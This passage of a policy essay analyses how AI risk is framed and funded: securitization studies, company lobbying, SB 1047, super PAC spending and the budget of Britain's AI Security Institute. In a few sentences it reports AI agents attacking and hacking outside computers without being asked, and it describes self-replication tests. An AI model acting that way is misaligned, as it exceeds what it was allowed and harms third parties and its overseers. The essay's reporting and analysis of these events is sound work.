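- **Normal politics:** the problem is manageable, and politicians can trade it off against other goods.

Researchers found risk language in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Regulation" made up about 20% of the codes, or labels, they applied to its text, and "militarization" made up under 2%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, the shares were about 3% and 11%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. The extinction statement of May 2023 counts as threat language on a global scale, or "macrosecuritization", because it presents humanity as in danger and compares AI with nuclear war.

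Passages coded "catastrophic" were also coded "control" 41 times but never "militarization". The code "adversary" overlapped with "militarization" 18 times and with "control" 13 times. In these texts, at least, discussions of catastrophe and of military rivalry seem to have been largely separate.

Comparing Biden's order with the commission's report cannot explain why they differ, because the year, the president and the institution are all different. Biden issued his order in 2023, while the report came from a national security body in 2019. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider whether Trump's first administration preferred the language of threats and Biden's the language of risks, but they call the evidence inconclusive, partly because Trump's order of December 2020 also leaned towards risk. All the government texts they cite date from 2019 to 2024, so the study does not directly cover the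 second Trump administration.

Their categories are still useful for later texts. The classified test in Trump's Order 14409 fits the theory, which counts secrecy among the exceptional measures that a threat can justify. But stronger security language does not always come with stronger legal force. Access under Trump's order is voluntary, which is hardly an emergency power, while Biden's order used milder language but required companies to report.

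Under the theory, an audience must also accept the claim. Analysing speeches cannot show whether an audience did, so other evidence is needed, such as survey experiments.

### Britain's change of approach

In the interpretive study *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) argues that this kind of language changed policy in Britain. Cheung finds that the release of generative AI models led to a sense of crisis and a picture of AI as a threat to humanity, and that the government changed its approach in response. The dates fit, since ministers went from calling regulation premature to hosting the Bletchley summit within eight months.

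Other causes could also explain the timing. ChatGPT itself surprised officials, companies had access to ministers, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead in some area. The study covers only one country, so it has no comparison case in which officials saw the same technology without the talk of extinction. The change also did not extend to binding law. Cheung's account plausibly explains why ministers acted when they did, but it is weaker evidence that the wording caused them to act.

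### What companies and African governments mean by safety

Companies also help define "safety", often in documents that officials read. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using the top 25 search results for each company, with collection ending in July 2025. It found that "safety" covered everything from biased answers to bioweapons and AI that deceives its makers. The companies described safety as a continuing process of testing, release and correction. They spread responsibility across developers, users and governments, but were much vaguer about who would answer for actual harm.

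The companies asked for limited regulation. Anthropic wanted it to be "as surgical as possible", and Google urged caution about new rules on liability. Both positions resemble the narrow definitions of harm in the American state laws, but De and colleagues did not study legislation, so the resemblance does not show that one influenced the other.

Their search terms partly explain the breadth they found. They searched for "trust", "responsibility", "transparency" and similar words as well as "safety", because they regard safety as closely connected to those values. Their corpus therefore shows how companies discuss a group of related ideas, but not what the companies themselves would count as "safety".

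Iluobe and Selvan (2026) found in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* that almost all the African governments they studied put development first. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, and the national strategies of thirteen countries and the Union's own strategy. They graded each document by hand because the collection was too small and varied for automated topic modelling.

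All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on development. Nigeria and Morocco received the top grade on safety, and six countries received the lowest. The dangers that governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, biased systems, cybercrime and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks, and found little sustained attention to "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power or advanced systems that pursue harmful goals.

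The line between structural and proximate risks is less clear than the result suggests. Kenya's strategy warns of "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which sound like structural risks, but Iluobe and Selvan mention them while discussing proximate ones. They also caution that strategies often promise more than governments can carry out, so a high safety grade reflects what a strategy says, not how well it is implemented.

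### How much depends on the reader

Most of these researchers have views about what AI policy should be, and several say so. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded their study, and they recommend managing AI as a risk instead of fighting it as a threat. Iluobe and Selvan argue that African governments neglect the long-term dangers, and they thank people they met at a conference of Effective Altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk.

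In *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, an essay for a science-studies society, Cheung (2024) wrote of "purported 'existential' threats" that made for attention-grabbing headlines, and asked regulators not to sidestep the effects of AI on public life today. Someone who starts from that position may be quick to see a crisis as manufactured. Iluobe and Selvan may be equally quick to see a focus on disinformation as short-sighted, though a government that has just been through a disputed election could call it common sense. The two studies' factual findings are compatible, since one concerns Britain and the other Africa, and the disagreement is over what deserved attention.

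Such commitments do more damage when no possible text could count as evidence against the thesis. De and colleagues argue that companies use talk of safety to strengthen their own authority, citing Google's preference for self-regulation as evidence. Google also wrote that some uses of AI could change society so much that leaving the decisions to companies "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues interpret this as a further claim to authority, because it treats outside control as the exception. They may be right, but it is hard to think of anything Google could have written that they would have read differently. They acknowledge that their readings are "situated", and they published their documents and coding scheme, so sceptics can check the analysis.

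Standards taken from a particular field have a similar effect. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* examines the G7's Hiroshima process, the Bletchley summit and OECD reports using ideas from Responsible Innovation, a school of thought that wants the public to help decide what technology is for. A summit about managing dangers will look incomplete by that standard, however well it manages them. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares one manifesto each from people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress and critics of present harms. It finds all three too sure of the future and recommends pragmatism. But manifestos can be expected to sound certain, and a single text is weak evidence about a whole movement.

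Counting words only partly protects researchers from finding what they expect. Guo and Zhang predicted that "robustness" and "reliability" would appear near "safety" in American texts, then treated what seems to be one mention of each as confirmation. A score with three decimal places made this evidence look firmer than it was, whereas interpretive researchers would at least have had to quote the sentence.

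### A turn towards security, and a dispute about meaning

The studies broadly agree that security and innovation are prominent in how powerful people discuss AI. Cybersecurity stands out in the EU documents, and "security" is the most frequent code in the American speech acts. Executives promise progress, and African governments promise development. Pérez-Urbina also describes a recent move in global debate from safety and ethics towards rapid innovation.

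There is less evidence of an actual shift. The African study reports what governments emphasised between 2023 and 2026 but does not compare the years. The American speech acts, if anything, moved in the opposite direction, from military rivalry in 2019 to regulation in 2023. The official texts are better evidence of the change after January 2025 than any of these studies, because anyone can compare Biden's order with Trump's.

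The studies disagree more sharply about whether governments that use the same words mean the same thing. Guo and Zhang think they do not, and that this blocks cooperation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found different meanings within a single government, but are more hopeful about cooperation. They argue that a state that makes its developers guard against bioweapons for its own protection also protects its neighbours, whatever either of them calls the policy. They accept that concern for national security can also feed an arms race.

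The laws and frameworks of the EU, California and China all address loss of control, which supports the more hopeful view on particular dangers. A program that averages everything governments write about AI will mostly miss this overlap, because loss of control takes up only a few paragraphs among hundreds of pages on product checks, labelling and discrimination. Governments can use "safety" to mean different things across their laws as a whole and still share a concern about losing control of a model.

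## Which groups pushed which wording

Official texts show that the vocabulary changed but rarely show who changed it. Evidence of who did comes from signatory lists, grants, lobbying letters, campaign accounts and leaked drafts, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

A direct quotation is the strongest evidence of where wording came from. Bernie Sanders quoted campaigners' call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" in his draft bill of March 2026, so its source is clear. A matching number is nearly as strong. Biden's officials chose 10^26 operations three months after Anderljung and colleagues suggested that figure. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, though both groups may have picked up the figure in the same conversations.

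Meetings and grants are weaker evidence, because officials often ignore the people they meet and funders look for people who already agree with them. Groups also don't necessarily get what they ask for in a consultation. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, Bakiner's analysis of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act found that groups described AI's dangers in different, often conflicting ways and also disagreed with lawmakers.

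| Group | Preferred words | Reason | Access | A text with the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers and their funders | "Frontier AI", "loss of control" | To aim rules at the most capable models | Grants, fellowships, summit invitations | Bletchley Declaration |
| Leading AI companies | "Frontier", "severe risks" | To keep rules narrow and partly voluntary, or to prevent disaster | Meetings with heads of government | Seoul commitments |
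| Investors and companies opposed to regulation | "Innovation", "dominance" | To avoid costs and stay ahead of China | Posts in the White House, campaign money | Trump's Order 14179 |
| Scholars of bias and rights | "Harms", "automated systems" | To protect people whom AI already affects | Posts in Biden's White House | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
| National-security officials | "National security", "cyber" | To defend against enemies and criminals | They help run the government | Trump's Order 14409 |
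| Populist left and right | "Superintelligence", as something to ban | To stop companies from taking control of people's lives | Seats in Congress, large audiences | Sanders and Casar's bill |
| Governments of poorer countries | "Capacity-building", "access" | To share in the benefits | Votes at the UN, hosting a summit | UN resolution of July 2024 |

### Safety researchers and their funders

Safety researchers thought carefully about which words to use with officials. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the forum of the Effective Altruism movement, compares six terms, including "advanced AI" and "superintelligence". It describes "frontier AI" as very helpful for discussing the most advanced current models, but warns that AI governance should not cover only those. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, explains that definitions and metaphors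 can affect policy agendas and how well a law can be enforced.

A few rich donors paid for much of this work. Castro, in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, points out that the Center for AI Safety received millions from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and that Elon Musk funded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 call for a pause. Castro was an opponent writing for the Center for Data Innovation, whose parent think tank takes money from technology companies. He left out the field's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

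Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Congress and federal departments through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Two months later it reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping fund AI advisers in Senate offices through a science association. Neither arrangement shows that a fellow or adviser put a particular word into a bill. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that AI safety became a funding area and its leaders gained influence with policymakers before anyone had agreed on what the term covered. That left funders some power to settle the term's meaning in practice.

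Castro has better evidence of access at Bletchley. The British government invited both organisations and put unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control at the top of the agenda. In her opening remarks, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, compared AI to the hole in the ozone layer and spoke of tackling "an existential problem". But the declaration that governments signed did not include the word "existential". Castro complained that the signatories had endorsed existential risk anyway, although the sentence he quoted from the declaration uses "catastrophic". Opponents of the idea could therefore apply the word to texts whose drafters had avoided it.

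The Center for AI Safety was closer to the drafting in California, where outside groups can formally sponsor bills. Its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Although the Center is known for a one-sentence statement about extinction, the bill's definition of "critical harm" covered events far less severe than that. Some of the narrowing probably came from the safety community itself, because a law needed thresholds that a court could use.

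### The companies divide over SB 1047 and state laws

Company leaders used "existential" most freely in May 2023. On 22 May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote of "the possibility of existential risk" in a post on governing superintelligence. Two days later, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind met Rishi Sunak in Downing Street. The government's account of the meeting listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", but did not identify who had raised them.

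The companies disagreed when California legislators tried to turn such warnings into legal duties with SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that Congress should set the rules and that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of the state. Google and Meta also objected, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, won many of them, and told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

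In 2025 the dispute moved to whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In March, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, citing competition with China. House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws into a budget bill. Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In September, Anthropic endorsed SB 53. By then, the industry had no single position on binding rules for catastrophic risk.

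Investors who opposed regulation had easy access to the administration after Trump returned to office. Trump made the venture capitalist David Sacks his adviser on AI. Vance warned in Paris that large companies might seek safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. Marc Andreessen had made the same argument in a widely read essay in June 2023, but Vance had worked in venture capital himself and probably didn't need to learn it from other investors.

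In 2023, Castro of the Center for Data Innovation complained that talk of extreme risk would hold back useful AI. More recently, the Center has argued that frontier laws should "remain focused" on models with exceptional risks and leave discrimination and surveillance to other laws. Both positions would limit regulation. An organisation can oppose a category while lawmakers are creating it, then defend a narrow definition of it when the alternative is a broader law.

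### Objections to the word "frontier"

Scholars of bias and rights disliked the new vocabulary from the start. In *Frontier AI*, Nerlich (2023) quotes Jack Stilgoe, a longtime advocate of responsible AI who took part in the Bletchley summit. Two weeks before the summit, Stilgoe wrote that the British government had "let the AI industry set the agenda".

Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI" because it does harm. Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) recalls the land grabs and gold rushes of the American frontier, and warns that people have long used the idea of territory free for the taking to justify exploiting others. Applied to AI, the metaphor can make taking other people's writing and artwork look like exploration.

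The systems that the term "frontier" excludes matter more than its colonial imagery. Few officials who use the word are thinking of the American West, but a law on frontier models will not cover a program that wrongly ends a family's benefits, because that program is far less capable than those models. Renaming the category "highly capable models" would remove the imagery without extending the law to the benefits program.

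The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American rights group, wants lawmakers to describe each harm accurately and choose a remedy to match. In a text that the Consumer Federation of America (2025) also published, EPIC distinguishes a chatbot that talks to children from an algorithm that sets grocery prices. This approach makes it hard to hide a particular product behind the general word "AI". It works less well for dangers that nobody has seen yet, since lawmakers cannot describe them accurately.

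These critics had access to government before the safety researchers' ideas took hold there. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who has studied science and inequality, led the White House science office while it drafted the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint uses the term "automated systems", which can cover even a simple scoring program. Harris's London speech and the civil-rights section of Biden's order continued this approach. Trump ended most of it at the federal level, but the Center for Data Innovation lists rules in Colorado and California that still regulate how organisations use automated decisions.

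### Security officials and poorer countries

National-security officials had less need to lobby, because Order 14409 puts the director of the NSA in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The agency's concerns therefore shape the definition directly. Outsiders know little about how the officials won that role, because most such discussions are secret. The security world also overlaps with the companies. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, whose members included people from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. When an official and a company both warn about Chinese AI, either could have influenced the other.

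Poorer countries' governments had little say in the early definitions of frontier AI, but they could vote in the UN General Assembly. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI "capacity-building" with more than 140 co-sponsors. The resolution called for help with skills and infrastructure and for closing the digital divide between countries. A government with few data centres and engineers may reasonably fear being left out of AI more than it fears a model that only a few foreign companies can build.

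These governments found the wording acceptable enough to co-sponsor the resolution, but China wrote the draft, and they might have chosen different words. China gained diplomatic support from the resolution and had AI products to sell. India had more control over the wording when it hosted the New Delhi summit, although that declaration also suited Washington and Beijing.

### Was "existential risk" an industry strategy?

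In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the Berlin research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives exaggerated future dangers so that discrimination and deepfakes would look minor and only the makers of AI would seem able to control it. Kayser-Bril contrasts them with the cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research.

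The timing gives him some support. Company leaders issued their warnings while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and they gained meetings with heads of government. Seconds after quoting the extinction statement, von der Leyen praised voluntary rules that American companies had adopted. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose systems out of the Act's "high-risk" category. In March 2023, Musk signed the call for a pause and incorporated his own AI company. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a more cautious version of the argument in 2025, suggesting that business "may shift discussions toward existential risks" and away from the harms of its products.

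Kayser-Bril's comparison with tobacco is weaker on intent, because historians can read the cigarette companies' internal papers and he cites nothing similar from AI companies. He thinks AI executives more likely noticed a powerful story and used it than met in secret. He also complains that none of the executives who called for the 2023 moratorium observed it. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the letter calling for it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

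The idea is also much older than the companies' need for it. Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002. Altman wrote in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei was working at Google in 2016 when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Both men could sincerely believe in the danger and later find the belief useful, but it would be an odd strategy, since they held the belief before they had a product to protect.

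SB 1047 is harder to interpret. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought the bill, which is surprising if companies wanted lawmakers to worry about future catastrophes instead of present harms, because the bill focused on those catastrophes. A defender of Kayser-Bril could reply that warnings were useful to companies only as long as they led to no legal duties. That explains OpenAI's behaviour quite well, but not why Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support and later endorsed SB 53, unless Anthropic expected those laws to hurt its rivals more. If support for binding rules and opposition to them both count as evidence of the same plan, the argument is very hard to disprove.

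The supposed strategy didn't work especially well in Europe either. Negotiators kept the AI Act's rules on hiring, credit and benefits, and added duties for the largest general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted those duties in late 2023 on behalf of European developers such as Mistral, citing innovation. When the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, it said it wanted to simplify regulation and improve competitiveness. The companies' strongest argument against regulation was therefore economic.

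The evidence suggests that company leaders gave the existing idea of existential risk a prestige that philosophers could not. In 2016, Obama's White House considered worries about superintelligence and concluded that they should have little effect on current policy. By 2023, ChatGPT had been released and people who built such systems had signed warnings about the risk. It is hard to separate the effects of these two changes.

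### The October 2025 statement against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published a new statement on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this would be safe and controllable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* reports a second condition, public support, and more than 700 signatories at the launch. Hinton signed again, but without the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed with him in 2023.

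The list of harms had grown as well. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* quotes a range from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" through losses of freedom and dignity to "even potential human extinction". This range is closer to Ord's idea of lost potential than the 2023 sentence was. It also gave people who don't expect machines to kill them other reasons to sign, such as jobs for a trade unionist or human dignity for a religious conservative. The signatories included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right, former Obama and Biden official Susan Rice, and the Pope's adviser on AI.

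The wording reached a legislature through Sanders's quotation in March 2026 and the ban he proposed with Casar in September, but allies who used the same word disagreed about the law. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse their ban. Steinhauser had earlier asked Trump and Xi for an enforceable deal. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

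Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference, on 15 September 2026. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) cites the event as an exception to the partisan divide, along with Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI after its AI system hacked another company. A shared vocabulary helps people like Sanders and Bannon appear together, and it puts pressure on both Republicans and Democrats. It leaves largely open who would enforce a ban and whether the ban would cover models already on sale.

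### Company leaders ask for limits in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct.

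Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Unlike the 2023 sentence on extinction, his new warning included a mechanism, a time frame and a cost, and it described an event that people would survive.

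Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei called his approach "pacing" and explained that he didn't mean halting training or technical progress. A supporter of Sanders's ban could therefore agree with most of Amodei's warning but reject his remedy.

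Trump opposed an AI slowdown days after CEOs called for one. He told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins, and called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they refused, it would prove the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage.

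Sacks and Kayser-Bril have almost opposite politics, but both think that company leaders use fear to get the rules they want. Kayser-Bril worries that this leaves present harms unregulated, while Sacks worries about burdens on the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offers a third version of this criticism. He agrees that commercial races make AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives, but he objects to letting Amodei decide the pace. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, so slowing everyone down could protect its position.

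The companies' actions over the following weeks don't clearly show whether they were sincere. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking other systems. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning might be sincere, but companies also list dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

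Trump then offered the voluntary accord of 29 September in place of binding limits. Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility", whereas Amodei called the accord only "a start". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include outside audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. Trump's term now appeared in a company leader's essay, but only as part of the accord's name, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

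### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

By then the split among the companies had reached elections, where two networks of super PACs were competing over AI policy. Super PACs are campaign groups that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who had co-written OpenAI's post on existential risk two years earlier, launched Leading the Future in August 2025 to support candidates who favoured light, national rules. The rival network, Public First, supported stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm in February 2026.

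*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the spending for the Intercept, and *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the main figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost in June, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

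Bores had written a law about catastrophic risk, and a network funded largely by an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors set out to keep him out of Congress. This is stronger evidence of what the donors wanted than anything in their public statements. His primary loss is poor evidence that voters rejected his views, because candidates lose primaries for many reasons. The records are incomplete. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

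The networks were more careful in the general election. When the Intercept published its analysis in late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Their candidates won all the safe races. Money spent on a safe candidate can't change the result, but it may make the winner more willing to talk to the groups' lobbyists.

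*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) found that most Republicans the super PACs backed lost. These defeats don't show that voters rejected the super PACs' views on AI, but Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It used "the AI industry" to mean its opponents, although Anthropic had helped fund Public First's side.

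## What happened to institutes, budgets and staff

Campaigners and companies fight over official wording partly because they expect money and staff to follow it. Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, which provides a reasonable test of that expectation. The British institute kept growing and did more work on loss of control than before. The American institute lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing, but it had also been short of money under its old name.

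The sums governments announce, allocate and spend often differ. In April 2025, Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) allocated £184 million to the research agency ARIA and £668 million to the UK Space Agency for the coming year (DSIT, 2025). The spending chart in DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) shows £152 million for ARIA and £756 million for the Space Agency. The chart doesn't show the AI institute separately, so the British figures below are announced or planned sums rather than actual spending.

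### The £100 million that came before "AI safety"

Sunak's government promised £100 million in spring 2023 for a Foundation Model Taskforce. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the money was originally for "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models", mainly to help the economy. In June the government turned the taskforce towards AI safety and put it under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the March letter calling for a pause. The taskforce added "frontier" to its name, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. Its new mandate was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI.

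The taskforce's new name is the best British evidence that a change of vocabulary can redirect resources. The budget already existed, and the turn to safety changed its planned use from infrastructure and public procurement to researchers who test models. But ministers had just seen ChatGPT and met the heads of three AI companies. A prime minister who had become worried about extinction would have changed both the taskforce's purpose and its name, so the new name may not have caused the change in spending.

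At its launch the institute planned to evaluate abilities that people could misuse, effects on society (including bias), the security of AI systems, and loss of control. By May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical researchers.

### What Kyle said would and wouldn't change

Peter Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, in Munich on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the name fitted "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". He said the staff were scientists who did not look into freedom of speech or decide what counted as bias. He used the word "safety" only in the institute's old name and the title of a scientific report.

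The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and also says that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, added that it had focused on security "from the start". The ministerial statement of 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), says the new name reflects priorities that the team had "always focused on".

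This is hard to reconcile with the institute's original remit. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that Sunak had asked the institute to study how AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce social biases, and that the institute had invited grant applications on those subjects. The two official claims are compatible only if the institute had done very little about bias despite its remit. That may well be true, since it was best known for testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot check, because the government has not published the institute's staff or spending by type of risk.

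Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department dealt with bias through work on AI assurance (ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy) and a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The competition opened in October 2023 with up to £400,000, about 0.6% of what the institute received for 2025/26 alone. Regulators also enforce discrimination law from their own budgets, so this is far from all that Britain spent on the problem. Still, Kyle's reply is a poor answer to the warning from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, who told Meyer that the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

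The AI Now Institute, an American research group that often criticises the industry, raised concerns about the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, argued that frontier models have security flaws that are hard to patch and that enemies might extract sensitive data from them. Superficial tests "under the banner of security" could give such models official approval before they were ready for military use. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry.

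On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude model in public services. The institute relies on Anthropic and its rivals for early access to their models. I find this dependence more troubling than the loss of the bias work, which other organisations could have taken on. It doesn't show that the institute was lenient with any company, and Kyle said in Munich that every model it had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards. But he also promised that the tests were not "a barrier to market access", which leaves open what would happen to a model that did very badly.

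### Loss of control stayed

The press release listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, but not loss of control. Meyer reasonably inferred from this that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok", but Kyle contradicted that in his speech. He said the staff wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided at all costs. His letter to the committee repeated the warning that danger might come "from the models themselves".

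The institute's work supports his claim. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks self-replication into smaller tasks, such as renting computers, obtaining a model's parameters and keeping a copy running. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December put the success rate on simplified versions of such tasks at about 5% for models from 2023 and 60% for those from 2025.

The institute also funded outside research. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000. Hogarth listed "human oversight over autonomous systems" among the fund's subjects. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund that had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. Companies, charities and other governments contributed, so only part of that sum is British public money.

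Ministers didn't always talk about this work readily. When an MP asked in March 2026 about research into AI's ability to evade human control, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, began with a general account of how the institute works with developers. By June a minister told Parliament more directly that the institute was looking closely at alignment, "something we are supporting in particular", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

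Some work on AI's effects on society also continued. The AI Security Institute's website features a study of AI persuasion, published in *Science*, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in experiments with chatbots that argued about politics. Its subject is close to the worry about manipulated opinion that Meyer thought the institute had given up. Persuasion can count as a security matter if a hostile state might use it, while bias is much harder to describe that way.

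The institute's stated purpose hardly changed. In the July 2025 written answer *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, the minister, Clark (2025), said it existed to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", a description broad enough to cover almost any AI risk. According to DSIT's accounts, by 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the main frontier developers.

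### The British budget before and after October 2026

Two months after the renaming, DSIT gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26, calling it "continued investment". The June 2025 Spending Review promised another £240 million, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes as part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan. That October, a table in DSIT (2025) spread the £240 million evenly over four years from 2026/27.

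That is £60 million a year, 9% less than in 2025/26 even before inflation. DSIT's overall research budget was due to grow in real terms over the same period, and ARIA's was to more than double. According to a footnote, the AI Security Institute's money was to "maintain current operations". So for well over a year, the institute gained a new team on criminal misuse and closer ties with defence from the turn to "security", but no larger budget. The institute has advertised £66 million "per financial year" to job applicants, slightly more than the plan provides.

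In October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without specifying a period. If ministers spread the money over the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute would have £100 million a year, two-thirds more than planned. Spread over ten years, the money would add only £12 million a year.

The same announcement is one of the few official texts that attach money to particular AI risks. It included £165 million for defence against biological threats, £100 million of it for a new laboratory that uses AI to detect them, and a total of £130 million for two cyber programmes. With the institute's share, funding under the heading "AI Security" came to £415 million. Outside that heading, the chancellor promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered the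 laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

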